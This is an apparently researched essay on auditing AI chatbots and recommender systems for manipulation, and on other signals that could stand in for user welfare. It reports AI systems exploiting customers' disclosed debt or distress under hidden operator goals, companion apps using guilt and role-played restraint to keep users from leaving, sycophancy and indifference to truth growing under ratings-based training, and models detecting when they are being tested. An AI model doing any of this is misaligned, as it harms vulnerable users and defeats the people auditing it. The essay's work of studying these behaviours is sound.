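To say that a system changed someone's judgment is to say what that judgment would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate it for feeds before a company releases them. They train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, infer each user's preferences from the choices, and simulate how those preferences would move under a new feed. They then compare the result with a set of "safe" preferences. Writing $x_t$ for the item a user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ for the user's preferences by then and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for the baseline preferences, the distance is

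$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The first term is how much the user values the chosen items, and the second is how much the same person would have valued them with the baseline preferences. A large gap means the feed is serving tastes the person would not otherwise have had.

Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with a feed that picks items at random. They call the second baseline natural shifts. The table gives the total value of what simulated users chose over ten steps, judged in three ways.

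| Feed | By the user's current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimised for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with both baselines added to the reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second feed has the highest engagement, but its users end up choosing things that their former selves would have found worthless. The third gives up some engagement and largely avoids this. However, its training rewarded it for the same scores that the table reports, so those scores aren't independent evidence that it is good for people. The users were also simulated, and the researchers had made some tastes easier to serve than others so that a long-term optimiser would gain by moving users towards them.

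Both baselines have faults, which the researchers acknowledge. If initial preferences are the standard, a user who comes to love jazz counts as a warning sign, and a system that followed the standard strictly would try to keep people as they were. On an established platform, earlier recommendations may also have shaped those initial preferences. The random feed allows for people changing by themselves, but it stands in for a baseline nobody can build, in which users survey everything available and choose freely. If most of the available videos are angry, a random feed will be mostly angry too. The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared two years later also had serious faults.

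Experiments with people also require a choice of baseline. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options in made-up dilemmas, talked to an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers had a hidden goal of steering people to a harmful option. In dilemmas about emotions and relationships, people moved towards a harmful option in 42 per cent of cases with these advisers and in 13 per cent of cases with advisers that were trying to help. The effect is therefore 42 points when measured from each person's first answer, but about 30 points when measured from helpful advice.

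No baseline will settle whether a change was legitimate, but an auditor can choose more than one before seeing the data and report results against each. If a feed looks harmless only when compared with last year's version of itself, that result depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

### Paired tests of the preference model

If a preference model supplies the reward, an auditor can test it without users. The auditor writes a message containing a false claim and two answers of similar length and tone, one that agrees with the claim and one that corrects it. If the model scores the agreeing answer higher, training will push the chatbot towards agreement on that kind of message. Repeating the test with a true claim shows whether the model rewards agreement regardless of accuracy or only when the user is right. Changing one line of the user's profile, for example from "confident" to "easily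 discouraged", shows whether the reward for agreement depends on the user.

Auditors need to sort pairs of answers by subject before averaging the results. *From Preference Data to Personalization* applied a similar comparison to human choices rather than to a trained preference model. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. On Chatbot Arena, the margin was 8.6 points overall but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim, such as a poor excuse for treating someone badly. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to capture differing values, the margin for such claims was −2.3 points. A developer who looked only at the overall margin on Chatbot Arena would have underestimated the preference for agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, where it mattered most.

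Paired tests are cheap, quick and easy to repeat after every round of training. They detect an incentive, but they can't show that a chatbot has learned to act on it or that anybody would be worse off. They also miss manipulation that takes more than one answer, such as slowly making a user dependent. Outside auditors usually can't run them because companies seldom release their preference models.

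### Standard prompts and simulated people

The simplest way to test the chatbot itself is to send every model the same list of prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known list for testing manipulative design, *DarkBench*. Its 660 prompts are meant to provoke six "dark patterns", a term borrowed from deceptive website design: favouring the developer's own brand, fostering a false friendship to retain the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase or summarise it. The team tested 14 language models, three of which also judged all the answers, including their own.

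The judges found the targeted behaviour in 48 per cent of conversations on average, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy the least common, at 13 per cent. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet such behaviour, because the prompts were written to bring it out. The harmful-content category includes helping with crimes, which need not manipulate the user, although leaving out the whole category only lowers the average to 47 per cent. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kran and colleagues tested them without the hidden instructions that companies add in their products. One judge, Google's Gemini, was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini models. A list of prompts like this is most useful for comparing versions of one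 product over time, provided nobody trains the product on it.

A fixed list of test prompts with no information about the user can't detect whether a system targets particular people. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful urges in two users out of a hundred would have passed most such tests. To detect targeting, an auditor needs simulated users who differ only in vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues wrote pairs of customer messages in which one customer says "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other says that money is not an issue. Other pairs varied how distressed the customer was, how much they knew, and whether they had someone to talk to. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then gave it a hidden goal of promoting the other option.

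They measure targeting by subtracting one customer group's increase in exploitative replies from another's. Suppose that giving the chatbot a goal raises the share of replies that exploit what the customer disclosed from 2 to 20 per cent for customers short of money, and from 2 to 10 per cent for the others. The increase is 18 points for the first group and 8 for the second, so the targeting effect is 10 points. Comparing the groups matters because a chatbot may be equally pushy with everyone, which is bad but isn't targeting.

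Of 15 models, 14 pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' disclosed distress or lack of money to do it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most about 2 per cent of replies. Across the nine open models with a plainly stated goal, the targeting effect was 10.4 points for money and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers short of money less than the other models did, and once advised such a customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

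Testing with simulated people is cheap and harms nobody, but it finds only the vulnerabilities that someone thought to simulate. The messages in this experiment were single requests with two options, whereas a real customer may mention a debt in passing after ten minutes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that placing a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A test that leaves out the product's memory of its users may therefore give too favourable a result.

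### Posing as a user of the real product

A sock-puppet account is one that an auditor runs while posing as an ordinary user. It lets the auditor test the product as the public gets it, including its hidden instructions and filters, without the company's permission. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used this method on six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app's memory wouldn't affect the result. They collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each app and sorted them by hand.

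| App | Replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were claiming to be neglected, hinting at something the user would miss out on, and role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

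The researchers then ran experiments to measure how such messages affect people, which sock puppets can't show. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When the companion instead replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The other four tactics worked less well, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

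A company that counted messages would have recorded this as approval. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. Curiosity accounted for the extra messages after the hint, and anger accounted for them after all five tactics, but enjoyment did not. The comparison makes the tactics look a little more manipulative than it should, because the control reply was a polite farewell, which gives people nothing to answer. A control reply that asked a harmless question would have separated the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary conversation. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, so they may not benefit the company for long.

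The audit covers only goodbyes, which appeared in between 12 and 23 per cent of conversations in the three real sets that the researchers examined. It also can't distinguish a tactic that the company wrote into the model's instructions from one that the model picked up in training or from romantic fiction. Testing with new accounts misses whatever an app does to people who have used it for months, and a company that recognises an auditor's accounts can treat them differently, as Volkswagen did when its cars detected emissions tests.

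### Randomised trials

Of these methods, only a trial that randomly assigns people to different systems directly measures an effect on people. The largest such trial on manipulation is Google DeepMind's, which the company used in evaluating its Gemini 3 Pro model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. A third of the participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no mention of tactics, and the rest read cards that argued for one side. The researchers then recorded whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part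 of their bonus.

The trial measured how often the model tried to manipulate people separately from its effect on them. A language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only the goal. Yet the two models were about equally effective on most measures. People tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because they noticed it, and more when it disparaged other groups. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that teaching an adviser established psychological tactics added almost nothing to the effect of giving it a hidden goal.

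Counting suspicious phrases and measuring effects on people are poor substitutes for each other. A person who changes their mind may have heard a good argument, and Akbulut and colleagues say that their measure of effect covers honest persuasion too. That measure also depends on the comparison group. Because the cards were one-sided, the trial shows the effect of a conversation relative to slanted reading, not how far people moved from an uninfluenced view. The model seemed least effective on health, possibly in part because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a company can't test in one market and assume the results hold in others.

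People's opinions of an adviser aren't much help in detecting manipulation either. In the emotional dilemmas, 86 per cent of people with the simpler manipulative adviser called it helpful, against 87 per cent with the neutral one. Only 8 per cent remarked on signs of an ulterior motive. For purchases, the figure was 13 per cent, and 29 per cent when the adviser used the psychological tactics.

Both trials measured effects within the session. To learn whether people are worse off, an auditor has to ask them later, as in the three-week trial of flattering advisers. The main obstacle is sample size. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each group, or 400 for a difference of 0.2. If a system harms only 2 per cent of its users, by one standard deviation each, the average effect is 0.02 standard deviations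 and the trial needs 40,000 people in each group. A trial that recruited only from that vulnerable 2 per cent would need about 16 in each group, but they are the people an ethics committee will be most reluctant to expose.

### Finding rare cases in logs

A company can search past conversations for manipulation, which avoids exposing anyone new to it. People can't read millions of conversations, so a classifier, usually another language model, flags the suspicious ones. The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations used this method. The search is difficult because manipulation may be rare and concentrated in a few users.

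Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random. Twenty involve vulnerable users, and the system manipulates half of those users and no one else. A classifier that catches all 10 cases and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 990 conversations would produce 10 true flags and about 10 false ones, so about half its flags would be wrong despite its high accuracy. A classifier that is right 83 per cent of the time on both manipulative and non-manipulative conversations would produce about 8 true flags and 168 false ones.

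Someone can read 20 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but reading can't make up for the small number of vulnerable users. The estimate that the system manipulates half of them rests on 20 people, so its margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. A company could truthfully publish the overall manipulation rate of 1 per cent, which would sound reassuring.

The auditor can fix this with stratified sampling, drawing a fixed number of conversations from each group. With 500 from vulnerable users and 500 from others, the same classifier would give 250 true flags and about 8 false ones, and the margin of error for vulnerable users would shrink to about 4 points. To estimate the rate for the whole service, the auditor weights each group's rate by the group's real share: $0.02 \times 50\% + 0.98 \times 0\% = 1\%$.

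Finding 500 conversations with vulnerable users means screening about 25,000. The screen can be fairly crude. If it catches 90 per cent of the conversations with vulnerable users and wrongly includes 2 per cent of the others, it selects 450 relevant conversations and 490 irrelevant ones, so nearly half of the selection is relevant instead of one in fifty. It will still miss people who never mention their troubles, and keeping a list of a company's most vulnerable customers is dangerous.

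Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. On test sets where half the replies were exploitative, the best classifiers were right 79 per cent of the time from the reply alone and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without special training reached 62 per cent at most. On a more natural mixture, where 9 per cent of replies were exploitative, the trained classifiers still did far better than chance but raised many more false alarms for each case they found.

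The classifiers also missed exploitation more often when the customer was vulnerable. On replies from open models, they missed 15 to 29 per cent of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, but only 8 to 16 per cent of those to the matched customers. A sentence that comforts someone in debt uses much the same words as one that exploits the debt. This difference in error rates can hide targeting. If a system manipulated 10 per cent of each group, and the classifier missed 30 per cent of cases among vulnerable users and 10 per cent among the rest, the measured rates would be 7 and 9 per cent, and vulnerable users would seem to be treated better. The auditor should therefore have people check a sample of unflagged conversations from each group and use the results to correct the rates.

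Auditors also can't tell from logs why a chatbot behaved as it did. When a chatbot was instructed to hide the goal, the classifiers still detected exploitation but could barely tell whether an operator had ordered it. Given one push ordered by an operator and one the model made by itself, they ranked the ordered one as more suspicious 61 per cent of the time for open models and 53 per cent for closed ones, where chance is 50. Training on several styles of concealment raised the figure for closed models to 84. Jiang and colleagues suggest a simpler solution, in which platforms require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their chatbots.

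### Regret and complaints

Auditors can also ask people afterwards whether they regret what they did. In *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported on more than 37,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension for flagging videos they wished they had not watched. They sent in 3,362 reports, and YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71 per cent of the reported videos. That share proves little, because people watch many recommended videos. More usefully, volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. But volunteers who install such a tool probably distrust YouTube already, and people may choose videos more carefully when they search.

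The Claude conversations suggest that asking participants after a delay detects regretted actions much better than false beliefs. A survey also misses people who have left, who may have the most to regret. An auditor can reduce these problems by choosing respondents at random, asking about a particular decision and setting the date of the question in advance.

Users often post complaints without being asked. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Some users had run tests similar to an auditor's. One proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT endorsed them all. Others pretended to be a different person, put the same question to a rival chatbot, or reversed the wording of a question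 to see whether the answer reversed too.

These complaints are good leads because they describe behaviour that anyone can try to reproduce, but they are a much weaker measure of how common or harmful it is. By a rough count of emotional words, about 9.5 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10 per cent was positive. Those who welcomed it were often dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and some credited it with saving their lives. They may be right, but targeted flattery would also be most likely to reach people like them, so their silence or praise isn't evidence that nothing is wrong. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake, though their data can't show whether those who welcomed it were better off a year later.

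Complaints also come disproportionately from people who notice the manipulation. A user who tests a chatbot with a flawed business plan is already suspicious of it. One poster lost all motivation and gave up a project after realising that their confidence had come from flattery. They would presumably not have complained a month earlier. An auditor can use complaints to decide what to test, then run the tests on people who have not complained.

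Following up also means repeating the tests after a fix. The simulated booking assistant would have passed a second audit that covered only false claims of success, because it had switched to talking people out of booking.

### Systems that collect votes or opinions

When a system exists to find out what a group thinks, someone can manipulate the result without deceiving any participant. Polis is an open-source platform that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used for consultations. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, can add statements, and then see a map that groups them with people of similar opinions. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations with nearly seven million votes in total.

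Fake accounts are the most obvious threat. If 45 of 100 participants agree with a statement and 55 disagree, 11 fake accounts that agree are enough to create a majority in favour. An auditor can look for accounts that vote identically or arrive in bursts, and can calculate how many fakes it would take to overturn each finding. Gelauff dropped two of 271 conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) notes that verifying voters' identities rules out this attack, though participants in the system it simulates could still manipulate the links between arguments. But verification may deter people who have reason to fear giving their names.

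The wording of statements matters even when every participant is real. In an American experiment reported in Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), 62 per cent of people said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. An auditor of a consultation can test for this effect by giving random halves of the participants different wordings of the same statement. The order of statements needs a similar test. California has long drawn the order of candidates on its ballots by lot, which allowed Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai to measure the effect of order in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). Being listed first gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points in primaries but had no detectable effect on their results in general elections.

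Polis has a stronger version of this problem, because the software decides which statements to show next and many people leave early. On average, participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. A statement added late reaches only the participants who are still there. The organisers also choose the opening statements and can reject new ones. The map always shows between two and five groups, and the software starts each calculation from the previous result, so Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups from the votes. He recommends that organisers reanalyse all the votes after a consultation closes. If a minority group appears under several starting points and several numbers of groups, the organisers can be fairly confident that it is real.

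*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind research system that writes a statement that people who disagree might all accept. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts a set of group statements, for example 32. A preference model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system chooses a winner by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

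An auditor can check each stage of the system. Participants can rank some of the drafts themselves to show whether the model predicts their choices accurately. If it predicts nine in ten of the majority's choices but only six in ten of the minority's, the minority's preferences have less influence on which draft is chosen. The auditor can also give the system seven opinions for a policy and three against, then the reverse, and check whether the resulting statements treat the three dissenters the same way. Finally, members of the minority can judge whether a statement represents their view correctly, without being told who or what wrote it.

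Tessler and colleagues, who include some of the system's developers, report that the first statements in the original experiments weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that the versions revised after criticism gave them somewhat more weight. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) stresses that, in the same experiments, support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. These findings are compatible, because a statement can report dissent generously while the discussion still moves people towards the majority. An audit of the text alone would not detect that movement.

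The system also optimises predicted endorsement, which is an approval signal, and a vague statement can easily win endorsement. Two people may both endorse "fair access to housing" when one means rent control and the other means new building. Asking participants separately what the statement implies for a particular case would reveal the disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that aiming at consensus may conflict with deliberation altogether. According to Volpe, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, never held that discussion should be organised to produce agreement.

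### What the law requires and who gets access

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

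The ban on manipulative techniques covers distortion that is only an effect of the system, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it was the objective. But the ban applies when people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so the regulator still needs a baseline for what they would have decided, and that baseline is disputed. The threshold of significant harm is also high. Keeping someone in a chat for an extra minute and a half surely falls below it, though keeping a lonely teenager there every night might not. Akbulut and colleagues point out that their experiments could not have tested for harm at that level, because causing it would be unethical.

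Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to such things as elections and mental well-being, and must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a company has met its obligations under the Act, which isn't the same as testing its feed for manipulation. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study these risks. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These duties don't apply to smaller services, such as a companion app with a few million users.

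In late 2026 two AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors inside either company could in principle run paired tests on preference models and draw stratified samples from logs, which nobody outside can do. How much they learn about manipulation will depend on whether the agreed scope of their work includes it.

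A model may behave differently when it is being tested, even if the auditor has full access. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports more signs of such awareness than before. Simulated customers who say in one sentence that money is extremely tight would be easy to recognise. GPT-6.1-sol's refusal to exploit them may reflect good safeguards, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, or it may be partly because the model recognised the test. Replaying real conversations up to the critical moment makes a test harder to recognise, and comparing the results with logs shows whether the model behaves the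 same way outside tests.

### Consent

The most realistic test would be on people who don't know they are taking part, and researchers have tried it. In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there over several months. The accounts posed, among other things, as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to guess the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that they could tailor the argument.

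The forum's members award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds, so the researchers could use deltas to measure approval. A draft of their paper reported that the AI comments won deltas several times as often as human ones. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules required people to disclose comments written by AI. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university reprimanded the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers had argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. But deceiving people about who is talking to them, in order to learn how easily they can be swayed, is itself the kind of manipulation an audit is supposed to prevent.

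Consent and safeguards for participants limit what an audit can measure. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical dilemmas, told everyone the truth afterwards and turned away people whose physical or mental health might have put them at risk. These precautions were right, but they mean the trial can't show how a manipulative adviser affects the people it would probably affect most. Auditors can gather some of the missing evidence by asking people to agree in advance to an unannounced test in the coming months, or by asking users to donate past conversations. For people in a crisis, past conversations and simulated users may be the only acceptable evidence.

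## Other signals that could stand in for welfare

A developer who finds that optimising approval rewards manipulation can optimise a different signal. The main proposals are to ask for ratings later, to count only agreement between people who usually disagree, to measure well-being directly, or to train on written principles. Each is also a proxy for welfare and can be gamed in its own way.

### Ratings given in hindsight

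Someone who rates shopping advice as soon as the conversation ends is partly rating a prediction, for example that the television will have the features the chatbot described. The chatbot can raise its rating by making the prediction more optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences first. Real consequences take time and may hurt someone, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them. After each conversation, a simulated user decides what to buy. A second language model, called the world model, then generates the result, for example that the television lacks the 8K resolution the user wanted. The rater sees this result before judging the conversation. Because the result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, a false claim about the resolution no longer raises the rating.

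The researchers tested the method in a simulated shop where only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,200 scored 0.8. Language models played the users and raters during training. Afterwards, 200 people shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B and rated it twice, once before and once after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

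| Outcome for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly equal, so a company that compared the two versions by those ratings, as is usual, would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The other differences are large, but the shoppers did not spend their own money, and the researchers had told them which feature to want.

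*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how training on immediate ratings affects a chatbot's honesty. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is speech that is indifferent to the truth. When the chatbot had no information about whether a product had a feature the user wanted, it claimed that the feature was there 20.9 per cent of the time before training and 84.5 per cent after. When it had been told that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent.

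To test whether training had confused the model about the facts or made it less likely to report them, the researchers compared its claims with the probabilities it gave to the same statements in a multiple-choice test. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the strength of the correlation between the two, so it is 0 when claims track the probabilities exactly and 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training, mainly because the model stopped reporting the answers it rated as probable. Paltering, which misleads people with true statements and so would escape a sentence-by-sentence fact-check, also became more harmful. It lowered a shopper's utility by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards.

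These effects come from intensive training on one narrow task with simulated raters. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by 7.9 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent in the shop. People also often disagreed about which answers counted as bullshit.

The weak point of hindsight training is the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do little harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. In one test with simulated users, average utility was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 after hindsight training with a large world model, and 0.12 when the small chatbot served as its own world model. But the chatbot still influences what the user decides, and it can raise its reward by steering people towards choices whose results the world model overrates. If the world model wrongly expects extended warranties to pay off, the chatbot will learn to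 recommend them. The risk is minor in a shop, where a table of features determines the best choice, but serious when someone asks whether to leave their spouse.

Hindsight can also be incomplete. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before the second rating, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have received a lower second rating for it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

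Community Notes is a system on X in which users write short notes adding context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for support from people who usually disagree. It codes a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that contributor $u$ gives note $n$ as

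$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general average and $i_u$ is how generously the contributor tends to rate notes. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the contributor and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the contributor and the note are on the same side of the scale. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness beyond what shared viewpoint explains. X publishes a note only if $i_n$ reaches 0.40 and the note meets some further conditions.

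Suppose 100 contributors rate two notes, and each would give an average note 0.4. Ninety of them sit at $+1$ on the scale and ten at $-1$. The ninety all call the first note helpful, but the ten give it only 0.2 on average, so its plain average is 0.92. Fitting both groups requires $i_n + f_n = 0.6$ and $i_n - f_n = -0.2$, so $i_n$ is 0.2 and the note stays hidden. Adding more supporters at $+1$ would not change that. Both groups give the second note 0.85 on average. Its plain average is therefore lower than the first note's, but its $i_n$ is 0.45, which is high enough for it to be shown.

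The actual calculation also pulls $i_n$ towards zero when a note has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. The second note would then need 72 real ratings to be published, and even a note that everyone called helpful would need 18.

Published notes seem to be fairly accurate. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. However, the automated checker in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) judged that 14.0 per cent of the health notes contributors had rated helpful were incorrect, though the checker makes mistakes too.

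Speed and coverage are much worse. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta's version publishes 6 per cent. Research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a note attached within 12 hours roughly halved reposts, while one attached after about 48 hours reduced them by less than 10 per cent. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked to have checked. Of those that Grok, X's chatbot, judged false, 25.4 per cent received a note saying so, and 27.5 per cent of these had one displayed, so about 7 per cent of the posts judged false carried a visible correction.

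Bridging makes it harder to manipulate scores with fake votes, because many accounts on one side achieve little. But a group's members can pretend to disagree with each other. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, calculated that accounts posing as opponents, using fewer than ten ratings per note, could lift up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and they have since added defences to it.

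Honest contributors may also start to vote strategically. Since September 2022, people have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Established contributors shifted more than newcomers, which suggests people were adapting to the rule. However, Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the rule from those of the takeover. If contributors rate notes by guessing what others will say, agreement becomes weaker evidence that a note is good.

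Faster publication tends to make manipulation easier. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. Over about ten months, this would have added 35,945 notes to X's 91,670. Randomly chosen raters found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's method published. The proposed method would also have made it harder for a single account to block a note, but five coordinated accounts could have pushed through 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0 per cent.

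The formula also has to measure agreement across the relevant divisions. X uses a single scale of viewpoints, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains as a precaution against overfitting. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns that a single scale may fail where people are divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics. Majority groups that disagree about politics could then agree on a note that misrepresents a minority.

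For personal advice, bridging has a more basic limitation, because it filters out only errors that one side makes and the other doesn't. People of every political persuasion enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel, so a flattering answer could easily pass a bridging test.

### Asking people what they value

A platform can also ask users directly whether their time was well spent. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president at YouTube, described one such system in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never see or answer the survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given, and checks the predictions against survey answers not used in training.

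Survey answers are probably a better signal than viewing time, because a person who watched until two in the morning can say it was a waste. But the system optimises predicted answers, so it relies on another preference model with its own errors. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Using stated preferences can also narrow a feed. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users chose fewer tweets from political opponents.

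Anderson and colleagues would ask people about their lives instead of the content. They want developers to offer an optional mode in which the chatbot acts as a "concierge", "collaborator" or "coach", and to judge it by what happens days or weeks later. Developers could use existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. Anderson and colleagues propose using these follow-ups first to evaluate chatbots, and to train them only after researchers have validated the measures.

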